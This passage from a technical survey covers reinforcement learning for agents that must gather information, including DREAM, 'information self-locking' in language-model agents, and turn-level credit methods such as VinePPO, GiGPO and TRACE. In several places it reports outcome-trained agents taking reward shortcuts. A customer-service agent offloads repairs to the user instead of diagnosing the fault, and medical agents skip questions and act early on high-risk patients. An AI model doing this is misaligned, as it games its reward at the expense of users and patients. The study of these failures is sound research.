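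The policy therefore got much of the benefit of memory without a training signal for how later steps would use what it stored. This is plausible for a transformer, which keeps a representation of every earlier observation by default. With exact velocity readings, neither change altered the error by more than about 0.3%. Li and colleagues also found that the size of a gradient at one moment in training did not predict how much worse the agent would perform without it, and they recommend short training runs as a better guide.

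### One episode to explore

An agent that remembers everything still has to obtain observations worth remembering. Liu and colleagues study this in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent practises on many related problems so it can solve new ones quickly. Each trial presents one problem, such as working in an unfamiliar kitchen. The agent gets one episode to explore, followed by one or more exploitation episodes, in which it tries to earn as much reward as possible.

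The standard method, RL², trains a single recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) on the whole trial, which is called end-to-end training. Exploration gets credit only through the rewards of later episodes, as a question does in the two-step example. The robot chef's chicken-and-egg problem arises because the training signal for exploration is an estimate of how much reward the agent will earn using what it has found. Early in training, the agent can't yet use good information, so the estimate is low whether the exploration was good or bad, and correcting it takes many episodes.

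Liu and colleagues analyze this in a setting where each episode is a single choice. In the exploration episode, one action reveals which problem the agent is facing, and the others reveal nothing. In the exploitation episode, one action earns a reward of 1, and the problem determines which one. The agent learns by tabular Q-learning. It keeps a table of each action's estimated future reward and takes the action with the highest estimate, except in a fraction ε of episodes, when it chooses at random.

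The end-to-end learner estimates the value of the revealing action from the estimated rewards of the actions that can follow it. These estimates start low because the agent has not yet learned which action earns a reward in which problem. It therefore takes the revealing action only by accident, about once every |A|/ε episodes, where |A| is the number of actions and ε is the fraction of choices made at random. With eight actions and ε = 0.1, that is once in 80 episodes. Each time, the agent gets one chance to learn how to use the information, and it often wastes that chance by picking a wrong action afterwards.

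### How many samples separate training saves

Liu and colleagues prove a bound for a longer version of this problem. Each episode now has H steps, with |A| possible actions at each step, and there are |M| different problems. One particular sequence of H actions reveals the problem during exploration. Another sequence, which differs from problem to problem, earns the reward. They ask how many samples the agent needs, on average, before its preferred exploration is certain to be right from then on. The results are

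separate training: at most of order |A|^H log(|A|^H)

end-to-end training: at least of order |A|^(2H) |M| log(|A|^H)

Training exploration separately from exploitation needs fewer samples by a factor of order |A|^H |M|. An end-to-end learner that acts at random finds the revealing sequence with probability 1/|A|^H. In the same trial it must also find the rewarded sequence, which has the same probability, and it must do this for each of the |M| problems. A learner with a separate exploration objective only has to find the sequence that reveals the problem, without also having to succeed by chance in the exploitation episode.

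With eight actions, eight problems and one step per episode, the end-to-end learner needs about 1,400 trials on average, while the separate learner needs a few dozen. The gap grows exponentially with episode length H. Because the construction has as many problems as action sequences, the factor is |A|^(2H), which is more than 4,000 for four actions and three steps.

The proof concerns tabular Q-learning, so it does not directly give a rate for policy gradients or neural networks. It also assumes that the agent always acts uniformly at random, so the agent keeps trying the revealing sequence however low its estimated value. The bound therefore leaves out the feedback loop in which a low estimate leads to fewer attempts, which keep the estimate low. It measures the delay caused by needing two lucky events in the same trial. Liu and colleagues found that with less random exploration the end-to-end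 learner became slower and the separate learner faster, as one would expect if the feedback loop adds to that delay.

### How DREAM trains exploration separately

The DREAM method trains exploration and exploitation with different signals. During training, it relies on a task ID, a label that identifies which problem the agent is facing but does not describe it.

An encoder turns the task ID into a short list of numbers, z, with some random noise added. The exploitation policy receives z and learns to use it to earn reward, so its learning no longer depends on good exploration. For example, a robot chef can learn to cook in kitchen 12 without searching it, because over many episodes z comes to contain the locations of that kitchen's ingredients.

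The task ID also identifies everything else about the kitchen, including the colour of its walls. DREAM discourages z from carrying such details with an information bottleneck, a penalty on the amount of information that z contains about the task ID. The encoder and the exploitation policy together maximize

expected reward − λ I(z; task ID)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A detail that does not help to earn reward only adds to the penalty, so the encoder learns to drop it.

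Next, a decoder learns to predict z from what the agent has seen in the exploration episode. Write q(z | τₜ) for the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the decoder gives to the correct z after t steps. The reward for the next exploration step is

log q(z | τₜ₊₁) − log q(z | τₜ) − c

averaged over the noise in z, with c a small penalty that encourages short exploration. A step earns reward if it makes the correct z more probable to the decoder. In the single-choice problem with eight possible tasks, the revealing action would raise the probability from 1/8 to 1, for a reward of log 8, or about 2.08, minus c. An action that reveals nothing would earn −c. The reward arrives immediately and does not depend on whether the exploitation policy can use the information. Later methods for language models apply a similar difference to the model's own probability of the correct answer.

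On a new problem the agent has no meaningful task ID. It explores, the decoder produces a z from what it found, and the exploitation policy uses that z to act. To prepare for this, the exploitation policy trains on the decoder's output in every other episode.

Rewarding an agent for gathering information can easily lead it to seek facts it doesn't need. Liu and colleagues prove that DREAM's objectives avoid this at their optimum, where the two policies together earn as much as an agent that knew the task ID. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the required functions, that the exploration episode is long enough, and that the agent can reach every relevant part of the environment in that episode.

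### Buses, fridges and a sign

Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with four earlier methods. E-RL² is a variant of RL². IMPORT also uses the task ID in training, by making its summary of the history more like an encoding of the ID, but it still trains exploration through later rewards. VariBAD trains its summary of the history to predict observations and rewards, which gives its belief tracking, but not its exploration, a separate training signal. PEARL explores by Thompson sampling, guessing which problem it faces and acting as if the guess were right. Instead of training a PEARL agent, the researchers calculated the best result that this kind of exploration could achieve.

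In the first grid world, four coloured buses each go near a different possible goal, and their destinations change from problem to problem. Grey buses never go anywhere useful. The agent loses 0.1 on every step until it reaches the goal, so it benefits from knowing which bus to take. After a million training steps, DREAM rode three of the coloured buses during exploration, inferred the destination of the fourth, and then went straight to the goal by the right bus. In a version with a map that shows all the destinations, DREAM learned to consult the map.

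E-RL² and IMPORT walked to the goal and earned no more than an agent could earn without exploring. VariBAD ended up at the same level after about three million steps. IMPORT's failure shows that access to the task ID was not enough alone, and VariBAD's suggests that a separate training signal for belief tracking was not enough either. PEARL fell short for a different reason. It guesses which problem it faces and acts as if the guess were right. An agent that knows the problem rides only the one bus it needs and never looks at a map, so acting on a guess does not lead PEARL to check all the buses or the map.

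A cooking task required the agent to find out which ingredients were in three fridges. Only DREAM came close to the best possible reward, both on the training problems and on one it had not seen. E-RL² sometimes looked in the fridges, but its return was 3.8 times lower and only slightly better than with no exploration.

The hardest test used camera images of a 3D room. A sign behind a barrier names a colour, and the agent must then collect an object of that colour. The reward is 1 for the right object and −1 for a wrong one. DREAM was the only method that learned to walk around the barrier and read the sign. The end-to-end methods avoided all the objects and earned close to 0, which is sensible for an agent that hasn't read the sign. If the three colours are equally likely, a guess is right a third of the time and earns −1/3 on average.

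Removing the information bottleneck hurt DREAM only in the world with grey buses, where the agent wasted its exploration on them. The other tasks contained no distracting details for the bottleneck to remove.

These differences are large, but each comes from three training runs per method, on tasks that Liu and colleagues designed to require a distinct exploration strategy. All their agents used Q-learning with neural networks. The experiments therefore show that the coupling also occurs beyond small tabular problems, but they don't test policy gradients.

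### The price of a task ID

During training, DREAM needs a label that identifies the problem it is working on. Liu and colleagues argue that such labels are easy to get, since a robot factory can number its training kitchens and a recommendation system already has usernames. The labels need not be perfect. When the researchers gave each problem in the map task three IDs and picked one at random each time, DREAM still reached the best possible return.

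The more demanding requirement is that problems recur. A task ID is an arbitrary label, so the encoder can learn what it stands for only through repeated practice on the same problem. A simulator can present the same patient or kitchen as often as the trainer likes. But an agent that learns from a stream of real cases, each seen once, would get a new ID every time and could not learn what any of them means.

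## Self-locking in language-model agents trained on outcomes

Unlike these earlier agents, language models keep the whole transcript, so they don't have to learn what to remember, and they can ask sensible questions before any reinforcement learning. But Zou and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that training on outcomes can still produce agents that ask uninformative questions and make little use of the replies. They call this information self-locking, because each weakness reduces the training signal that would correct the other.

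### Two tasks with visible beliefs

Zou and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent has to write down its belief as a list of numbers. The agent alternates between asking a question (action selection) and revising the list after the reply (belief tracking).

In the preference-estimation task, PE-G, the agent estimates how much a user cares about each of several film attributes. It knows every film's score on every attribute. On each turn, it picks two films and two or three attributes, depending on the version, and the user says which film is better on those attributes alone. The agent's estimates all start at 0.5. After at most ten turns, it earns a reward of 1 if its final estimates are sufficiently closer to the user's true weights than the initial ones.

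A comparison counts as informative if neither film is better on all the chosen attributes. Suppose film A scores 0.9 for acting and 0.3 for music, while film B scores 0.4 and 0.8. A user who prefers A cares more about acting. If A were better on both, every user would prefer it, and the agent would learn nothing from the reply. The measure of belief tracking is the rise in cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) between the agent's estimates of the user's weights and the true weights.

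In MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a patient and a medical question with four possible answers. It can then question the patient, played by a 14-billion-parameter language model, for up to eight turns. Informativeness is the number of new clinical facts in each reply. Belief tracking is the change in the correct answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer. If all four answers start at 0.5, and the correct answer rises to 0.7 while the highest-scoring wrong answer rises to 0.6, belief tracking is 0.1.

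These measures are rough. They count a new medical fact even if it is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a film comparison even if earlier replies already settle it. The measures of belief tracking also depend on the questions the agent asks, since an agent that gets no useful replies will make little progress however well it interprets them.

As a check, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade both abilities on three tasks. They compared ordinary PPO with AREW, their own remedy, which adds feedback on individual steps. The PPO agent scored lower than the AREW agent on both abilities in all three tasks, by both GPT-5's grades and the original measures. On MediQ, however, the gap in asking was only 0.06 by GPT-5's grades, compared with 0.32 by the original measure. The original measures may favour AREW because its feedback uses much the same criteria.

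### Higher reward without better questions

During PPO training on both tasks, the reward rose and belief tracking improved a little, but the questions did not become more informative and sometimes became less so. Zou and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven tasks in all. In PE-F, each comparison covers all the attributes (six or eight). In FloDial, the agent diagnoses technical faults by asking yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average reward on test problems, multiplied by 100.

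| Task | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, PPO | Llama, untrained | Llama, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-G, two attributes | 15.00 | 24.00 | 18.00 | 27.33 |
| PE-G, three attributes | 10.00 | 18.33 | 12.33 | 11.00 |
| PE-F, eight attributes | 2.67 | 30.52 | 3.14 | 55.21 |
| PE-F, six attributes | 4.20 | 32.03 | 5.70 | 6.00 |
| MediQ | 39.00 | 50.50 | 35.25 | 63.50 |
| FloDial, easy | 24.33 | 37.33 | 24.33 | 24.33 |
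| FloDial, hard | 13.33 | 21.33 | 17.33 | 31.00 |

Reward rose in 12 of the 14 cases, though by only 0.3 points in one of them. Still, on the three-attribute film task, Qwen reached 18.33 with PPO but 80.33 with AREW, so it could learn far more than outcome training had taught it.

Self-locking also appeared under GRPO and its variant GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of a whole response instead of each token. Both used groups of only three rollouts per problem, so these runs do not show whether larger groups would help.

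### The same questions with a better interpreter

To find out why the questions fail to improve, Zou and colleagues held the sequences of questions fixed and changed only what processed the replies. Either the agent updated its own belief, or a hand-written rule or a frontier language model updated it instead. More informative sequences were much more likely to end in a high reward with the stronger updater, but the correlation was weak when the agent did its own updating.

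The two-step example shows the same pattern. If the agent asks half the time, the correlation between asking and answering correctly is 0.05 when the agent follows the reply 55% of the time, and 0.58 when it always does.

This is the strongest of the three observations because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause. However, a frontier model also has more medical knowledge than a 7-billion-parameter agent. That knowledge could raise the score for every sequence, but it would not obviously make the score depend more on how informative the questions are. The film task avoids this problem because a hand-written rule can update the weights without outside knowledge.

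### Replacing every reply with "Unknown"

The third observation concerns the reverse effect, that of poor questions on belief tracking. In MediQ, Zou and colleagues replaced every patient reply with "Unknown" and measured how far the agent's score fell.

| Agent | Normal replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

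Belief consistency rose from 78.7 to 92.8 over the same training. Zou and colleagues do not define this measure formally but describe it as the agent sticking to its initial judgement. They conclude that the trained agent relies less on what the patient tells it and has become "stubborn".

A more benign explanation for the smaller drop is that the agent may have become better at using the opening description and the answer options. Its score with no information from the patient rose by 25 points during training, compared with 19.75 points with normal replies. If the agent can solve more cases from the opening description, there are fewer left for the replies to help with.

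Measuring the share of errors that replies correct allows for this. Before training, the agent got 69.5% of cases wrong without replies, and real replies reduced the error rate by 10.75 percentage points, correcting about 15% of those errors. After training, it got 44.5% wrong without replies, and replies reduced the error rate by 5.5 points, correcting about 12%. By this measure, the agent used replies poorly both before and after training. Its use of them declined only slightly, and the remaining cases were probably harder.

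The word "Unknown" may also have affected the two agents differently. The untrained agent's 30.50 is not far above the 25 that random guessing would earn, perhaps because the agent changed its scores after receiving "Unknown". An agent should not change its belief after such a reply, and training may have taught it not to. If Zou and colleagues measured belief consistency with the replies replaced, some of the increase would reflect this improvement.

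The two drops also differ by only 5.25 points. All four scores are multiples of 0.25, which would fit a test set of 400 cases. With 400 independent cases per score, the standard error of that difference would be almost 5 points, though using the same cases in all four conditions would probably reduce it. The scores with normal replies don't match the main results for either model, so this test apparently used different runs or settings.

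A control with complete information would help to separate the explanations. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for planning agents that must question a human, includes one. It measures the asking gap, which is the difference in quality between an agent's first plan when it has all the facts and its first plan when some are hidden. If the trained MediQ agent scored 62 with the patient's full record, it would have almost nothing left to gain by asking. If it scored 85, its questions or its use of the replies would be failing badly.

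### The theorem

Zou and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why the two weaknesses persist. It uses two quantities, both based on confidence in the truth, which is the probability that a belief assigns to the correct hidden state.

The first, I, measures how informative the questions are. It is the expected rise in confidence over a rollout if a perfect Bayesian reasoner processed the replies. The second, C, measures how much the agent itself learns from the replies. It is the expected sum of the upward steps in the agent's confidence. C ignores downward steps, so it is 0.4 for an agent whose confidence goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.5 and up to 0.7 again, although its confidence has risen by only 0.2 overall.

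An agent is in the locking regime if I and C are both below chosen thresholds, δ and ε. Theorem 3.4 limits how much one training update of size η can improve each quantity there:

rise in I ≤ η (0 × I + α × C) + o(η)

rise in C ≤ η (β_I × I + β_C × C) + o(η)

Here α, β_I and β_C are positive constants, and o(η) is a remainder that shrinks faster than η. In matrix form, the top row is (0, α) and the bottom row is (β_I, β_C).

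The zero means that the limit on how much the questions can improve depends only on C, through α, and not on how informative they already are. If the agent absorbs almost nothing, its questions can barely improve. The entry β_I reflects the agent's need for evidence to learn from. The last entry, β_C, allows the agent to get better at using the evidence it already gets. This would explain why belief tracking improved slightly in the experiments while the questions did not.

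The top row follows from comparing two questions that the agent could ask from the same belief. By assumption, any harm they do to the agent's confidence is the same on average, so it cancels. Any benefit is at most a constant times C. When C is small, the two questions therefore lead to similar confidence and similar rewards, so their advantages and the policy gradient are also small.

This is a claim about the true gradient, so collecting more rollouts would not remove the problem.

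A low C can mean that the agent misreads replies or that it rarely gets informative ones. In the two-step example, an agent that interprets every reply perfectly but asks only 1% of the time has I = C = 0.005, which puts it in the locking regime if the thresholds are higher than that.

### What the theorem assumes and what it shows

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The hidden state stays fixed during a rollout, and each question has one definite reply.
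- The expected reward depends only on the agent's final confidence in the truth. It never falls as confidence rises, and it changes at a limited rate.
- From any given belief, every question does the same expected harm to the agent's confidence.
- The expected gain in confidence from a single step is at most a constant times C.
- From any belief that the agent can reach, a perfect reasoner could gain at most a constant times I from the agent's remaining questions.
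- A small difference in confidence now leads to at most a proportionally small difference later.
- The gradients of I, C and the policy's log-probabilities are bounded, and small updates change I and C almost linearly.

The second assumption rules out both a penalty for each question and an agent that knows the evidence is incomplete but answers anyway. The third rules out an agent that interprets replies backwards, because informative questions would harm it more than uninformative ones.

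The proof also relies on assumptions it doesn't list. For the top row, it compares only the average confidence that each question leads to, which is enough if reward rises linearly with confidence but not in general. The bottom row has a larger gap. Suppose an agent's questions are useless and its confidence starts at 0.5, sometimes falls to 0 and never rises. Then I and C are both zero, and the proof gives a training signal of zero for belief tracking as well. But rollouts in which confidence stays at 0.5 earn more reward, so the agent does get a signal to stop damaging its belief. The proof omits this signal because it treats the starting confidence as a baseline that cancels out.

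The theorem also gives a minimum time in the locking regime. Leaving aside small corrections, an agent that starts with informativeness I₀ must stay for at least

K = log(ε / I₀) / (ηm)

updates, where m is the larger of α and β_I + β_C. This version requires C to start no higher than I, and δ to be at least as large as ε. The reason for the formula is that the larger of the two quantities can grow by at most a factor of about 1 + ηm per update. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 would take at least 230 updates if ηm were 0.01, but only 23 if it were 0.1. The PPO runs lasted 200 updates. Without a value for m, the formula cannot predict whether an agent should have escaped in that time.

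The result therefore gives a lower bound on the delay, but it doesn't prove that the agent is stuck permanently, as the symmetric memory controllers are. The delay can be much longer than the bound. In the two-step example without a penalty, an agent that asks a tenth as often takes roughly ten times as long to escape, while the bound grows only by a fixed amount.

Another limitation is that the theorem considers two hypothetical updates, one using only the gradient for asking and the other using only the gradient for belief tracking. A real update applies both gradients to the same network. Learning to interpret replies could therefore change which questions the agent asks, for better or worse, and the theorem does not bound that effect.

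### Letting the user do the repairs

Zou and colleagues also trained a customer-service agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which both the agent and a simulated user can act on the system that needs fixing. When trained with plain PPO, the agent learned to let the user do the repairs.

This looks like another way to earn reward without gathering information. If the user can get the service working, the agent can succeed without finding out what was wrong. A careful diagnosis that ends in the same repair would get the same final score, so the score does little to reinforce diagnosis.

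However, some repairs are the user's job. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) gives an example from the benchmark's telecom tasks in which the agent mistakenly attempts a step it cannot perform. The corrected version guides the user through it. Handing over a repair is a shortcut only if the agent has skipped checks it could have made or relies on the user to work out what to do. A simulated user who carries out the requested steps and nothing else would expose such reliance, because the agent's success rate would fall.

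### Evidence from other agents

Some later papers, such as *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), cite self-locking as a known problem without repeating the experiments. The closest independent tests use different tasks and support parts of the account.

Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, on their three simulated clinical tasks. Because they wrote the simulators, they could calculate the best sequence of questions for every patient. They also checked that the benefit of asking outweighed the penalty for it, and that the untrained model sometimes produced a near-optimal consultation. Training with GRPO on the outcome reward alone often raised the average score even as the agent came to ask only one question or commit too early. In one example of high-risk abdominal pain, the best policy requests four findings before it starts emergency treatment,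 but the trained agent acted after one.

In another experiment, supervised training had already taught the agent to gather evidence carefully. Reinforcement learning then raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but its performance on high-risk patients got worse. The theorem applies only to agents that start in the locking regime, so it does not explain how a competent agent might enter it.

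The penalty of 0.03 per question offers a simpler explanation. In the diagnosis task, two of the 60 test patients were high-risk. Dropping a question from every consultation therefore raises the average reward unless it lowers the reward by more than 0.9 per high-risk patient, assuming that it makes no difference to the other patients' outcomes. A better agent would ask the extra question only when earlier replies pointed to danger, but dropping it for everyone can still raise the average reward. These results confirm that reward can rise as questioning gets worse, but they do not establish weak belief tracking as the cause. Two high-risk patients are also too few to estimate reliably how often the agent would miss an emergency.

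*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied three vision-language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The agents had to gather visual evidence before answering, for example by lifting cups to find a hidden object. Averaged over three benchmarks, outcome training lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO. Most of the losses came from the two benchmarks the agents had not trained on. On new games from the training tasks, GRPO raised accuracy slightly for two models and by 6 points for the third. Training lasted at most 50 updates, so longer runs might have given different results.

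Before each action, some of the agents wrote down which answers they still considered possible. Depending on the model and benchmark, the untrained models gave an answer on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had just listed several possible answers.

Sin and colleagues then trained the agents with a reward for continuing to look when the evidence was incomplete and answering when it was sufficient. This cut the figure to between 0.1% and 2.2%, and accuracy rose by 17.1 points on average over the untrained models. But the agents' lists of possible answers did not become consistently more accurate, and the agents gathered about as much evidence per step as before. When the researchers rewarded one model only for the accuracy of its list, it did no better than the untrained version.

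This complicates the division into asking and belief tracking. An agent can hold a reasonable belief and still fail to act on it, a case the theorem's second assumption excludes. The remedy is then to train the decision to stop, even if the agent's questions and beliefs don't improve.

The same disconnect can make an agent search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that when tool-using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters judge their results useless, that judgement rarely leads them to stop. Telling one of them, Qwen3-8B, that it could answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but for the wrong reasons. On questions where a failing source would have recovered after three attempts, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites work by Engländer and colleagues in which agents often did not use helpful information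 they had found in their environment.

The agents trained on outcomes in these studies all had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. The theory suggests that a larger model should have less trouble if it begins with better belief tracking, because informative questions would then earn more reward from the start. Zou and colleagues tested one stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, without further training. It scored 74.67 on MediQ, well above the untrained smaller models' 39.00 and 35.25, but on the two-attribute film task it scored 17.11, slightly below Llama's 18.00. Strong general reasoning therefore does not ensure a good start on every task. Repeating the fixed-question test on a larger model during training would show whether its belief updates still hide the value of good questions.

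## One outcome score for many steps: noise and turn-level credit

An agent that uses replies well can still be slow to learn which questions to ask. For such an agent, the true gradient reinforces useful questions, but training estimates that gradient from a sample of rollouts with one score each, and random variation in those scores can hide a question's effect. Several methods try to reduce this noise by giving each turn its own credit. Whether they also help an agent that can't yet use the replies depends on how they measure a turn's value.

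### Right on average, wrong in single rollouts

Suppose the agent with the coughing patient asks about the change of medicine half the time and, independently, asks about sleep half the time. The sleep question is useless. The agent is right in 84% of rollouts with the medicine question and 60% of those without it, so it is right in 72% overall. With 0.72 as the baseline, every action in a successful rollout gets a multiplier of +0.28, and every action in a failed one gets −0.72.

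The trainer therefore strengthens the sleep question in 72% of the rollouts that contain it, and weakens the medicine question in 16% of the rollouts that contain that one. The averages are still right:

medicine question: 0.84 × 0.28 − 0.16 × 0.72 = 0.12

sleep question: 0.72 × 0.28 − 0.28 × 0.72 = 0

With unlimited rollouts, training would need no finer credit than this. But individual multipliers vary around their averages with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.45, several times the difference between those averages.

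For a question that raises success from 50% to 60%, n rollouts with it and n without it give a measured difference with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.6 × 0.4 / n) = 0.7 / √n

The standard error of the difference falls to 0.05, half of the true difference, at n = 196. The trainer therefore needs about 200 rollouts with the question and 200 without it for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. Even then, the measured difference will be smaller than two standard errors about half the time.

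The required number of rollouts grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a one-percentage-point effect from a question takes about 20,000 rollouts of each kind. This is a problem in long tasks, where many steps each contribute a little. Rare questions also increase the total number of rollouts needed. If the agent asks the ten-point question only 1% of the time, the trainer needs about 10,000 rollouts to collect enough that contain it.

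Training can work even if individual updates are not statistically significant. When the updates are small, their errors largely cancel over time, so noise mainly slows learning. Noise does lasting damage if a series of unlucky outcomes makes the agent stop asking questions before the errors have cancelled.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

GRPO compares rollouts of the same problem, so a group with identical outcomes provides no learning signal. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight contains only failures with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. At a 1% success rate, this probability rises to about 92%. Easy problems are affected too, since at a 95% success rate about 66% of groups contain only successes.

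At a 5% success rate, another 28% of groups contain exactly one success. Every action in the successful rollout gets a large positive advantage, including any useless questions. Most of the training signal for the problem therefore comes from a few lucky rollouts.

Groups of 64 would reduce the share of all-failure groups to about 4%, but would require eight times as many rollouts per problem. They would not increase the true gradient, which also tends to be small when nearly every rollout fails, as the bound by Razin and colleagues implies. Training on outcome scores also discards evidence from all-failure groups. One rollout may have found the right document and then misread a date, but it gets the same outcome score as a rollout that found nothing.

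### Memory and credit in the T-maze

When a long delay separates an informative action from its reward, the agent may forget what it learned, or training may fail to connect the reward with the action. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) built two mazes to separate these problems.

In both mazes, the agent walks down a corridor and must turn toward a goal at the far end. A sign near the start shows which way to turn. In the passive maze, the agent starts at the sign and sees it without doing anything. In the active maze, the sign is one step to the left, while the corridor runs to the right. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct final turn and a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule in the corridor. The schedule leaves time for the step to the left. An agent that walks straight down the corridor and guesses receives an average reward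 of 0.5.

Ni and colleagues define a task's credit assignment length as, roughly, the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than its alternatives. It is 1 in the passive maze, because the penalty for a wrong move is immediate. In the active maze it is the length of the whole episode, because the step to the left does not affect the reward until the final turn. In both mazes, the agent must remember the sign until the end.

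The researchers trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network) from scratch, with ten runs per setting. The transformers solved passive mazes of every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps, while the LSTMs began to fail at 250. In active mazes of 20 to 500 steps, both failed at 250, although the transformers did better at around 100. More layers helped the transformers in the shorter active mazes but not in the longer ones.

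The transformers could therefore remember a sign for 1,500 steps but could not learn to walk one step to see it when the reward was 250 steps away. Coupling may be part of the reason, since the agent can learn to follow the sign only after it has stepped left. Training a transformer on the passive maze before the active one would test this.

A second task suggests that delay alone can cause failure. In Key-to-Door, the agent picks up a key, spends a long time collecting apples and then reaches a door. The agent doesn't have to interpret the key and needs little memory, but both kinds of network had low success rates at 250 steps. The rewards from the apples are unrelated to the key and add noise to its apparent value. The maze agents learned by Q-learning, so their results do not directly measure the variance of a policy gradient.

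These were small networks that started with no skills. Later agents start from language models that already search sometimes, which gives outcome training something to reinforce. In *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GRPO with only an outcome reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a web-research benchmark from 7.2 to 30.0, in rollouts of up to 60 tool calls. The result shows that an agent can learn from outcomes even when it takes a long sequence of information-gathering actions, although a tool call is not equivalent to a step in a maze.

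Hung and colleagues, who proposed temporal value transport in 2018, introduced the passive and active versions of such tasks. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, their method credits that moment with the reward the agent now expects. RUDDER, proposed by Arjona-Medina and colleagues in 2019, trains a network to predict the final reward from the steps so far and credits each step with the change in the prediction. Both methods shorten the delay, but temporal value transport credits a look at the sign only if the agent later recalls it, and RUDDER does so only if looking at the sign has tended to lead to success, so neither gives much help to an agent that doesn't yet use the sign.

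### Branching from an intermediate point

A trainer can also estimate the value of an intermediate point by restarting the agent there many times. This is easy in maths problems, because the state is just the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) feeds the first part of a solution back into the model, samples K new continuations and averages their rewards. The advantage of a step is the estimated value after it minus the estimated value before it. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased even when K is 1, and a larger K makes it less noisy.

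Branching is especially useful for scoring steps that don't matter. Once a solution reaches a point from which the model always succeeds, each later step gets an advantage of zero. GRPO would give those steps the same positive score as the step that solved the problem. In the solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined, most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

With nine continuations per point, VinePPO outperformed both PPO and GRPO on two sets of maths problems, using models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Each update took up to five times as long as with PPO for the small model and twice as long for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one. Increasing the continuations from one to three and then nine improved the small model's accuracy. VinePPO and PPO differed only in how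 they estimated values, so better estimates explain the gain, though part of it came from avoiding the errors of PPO's critic.

Information-gathering agents are harder to restart because the trainer must return the website or simulated patient to its earlier state as well as replay the text. The reply also adds randomness. In the cough example, the value is 0.72 before the medicine question and rises to 0.75 after a yes or 0.92 after a no. The question therefore seems to be worth +0.03 with one patient and +0.20 with another. Its true advantage is the average over patients, 0.12.

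Branching does not remove the coupling, because the current policy generates the continuations. If the agent uses replies too poorly for asking to raise its expected score, sampling more continuations only makes training discourage the question more reliably.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Extra continuations take a lot of time and compute when each one calls tools. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, instead compare actions within the rollouts already collected for GRPO. Several rollouts of the same task often pass through the same state, such as a room or web page. For each recurring state, their method, GiGPO, groups the actions taken there and computes the discounted reward that followed each one. An action's step-level advantage is its discounted reward minus the average for that state, and GiGPO adds this to the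 usual GRPO advantage of the whole rollout.

For example, suppose a shopping agent clicks on the wrong item in one rollout, goes back to the search results, and then buys the right one. In another rollout, it goes from the same search results to the next page and never finds the item. Of the three actions taken from those results, GiGPO ranks choosing the right item first, clicking on the wrong item second because its reward came later, and going to the next page last.

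A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, using groups of eight attempts, completed 77.6% of the household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark. The same model trained with GiGPO completed 90.8%. In the simulated shop WebShop, GiGPO raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.8%, or to 75.2% when it did not divide by the standard deviation. These success rates are averages of three runs. GiGPO's comparisons within state groups added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the state groups contained more than one visit and so allowed a comparison.

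However, GiGPO matches states of the environment, while an informative action changes what the agent knows. An agent that looks in a drawer and comes back is in the same room with a longer history. In a medical consultation, the illness never changes, so all the turns might fall into one group. Suppose this happens in the cough example, with no discounting, and the agent asks the medicine question in half the rollouts and diagnoses at once in the rest. Rollouts with a question contribute two turns each, which raises the group average from 0.72 to 0.76. Asking then gets an advantage of +0.08 instead of the true +0.12, and diagnosing at once gets −0.16 instead of −0.12. The expected gradient for asking is still 0.06, because the baseline error is the same for both actions and cancels out.

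Discounting can make a useful question look worse than answering at once. If each extra turn multiplies the final reward by 0.95, a question that raises success from 60% to 62% has a discounted value of 0.589, compared with 0.60 for answering immediately. GiGPO also gives no signal when the whole group fails and there are no intermediate rewards, since every return is zero.

The method is less useful when states rarely recur, and with no recurring states it reduces to GRPO. In the web-research experiments by Tao and colleagues, it did worse than GRPO with both models. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes a related method, GraphGPO, which joins a group's rollouts into a graph and credits each transition for progress along the shortest path. Both methods rely on what happened later in the sampled rollouts, so if the agent never uses a reply, neither will identify asking as a step that leads to success.

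### TRACE: a frozen model as the reader

TRACE measures progress without relying on the current policy. Tao and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. After each tool call, this copy calculates the probability of the known correct answer given the transcript so far. Write ℓₖ for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls. The remaining distance from certainty, plus a small constant, is

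dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

and the credit for the next call is

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

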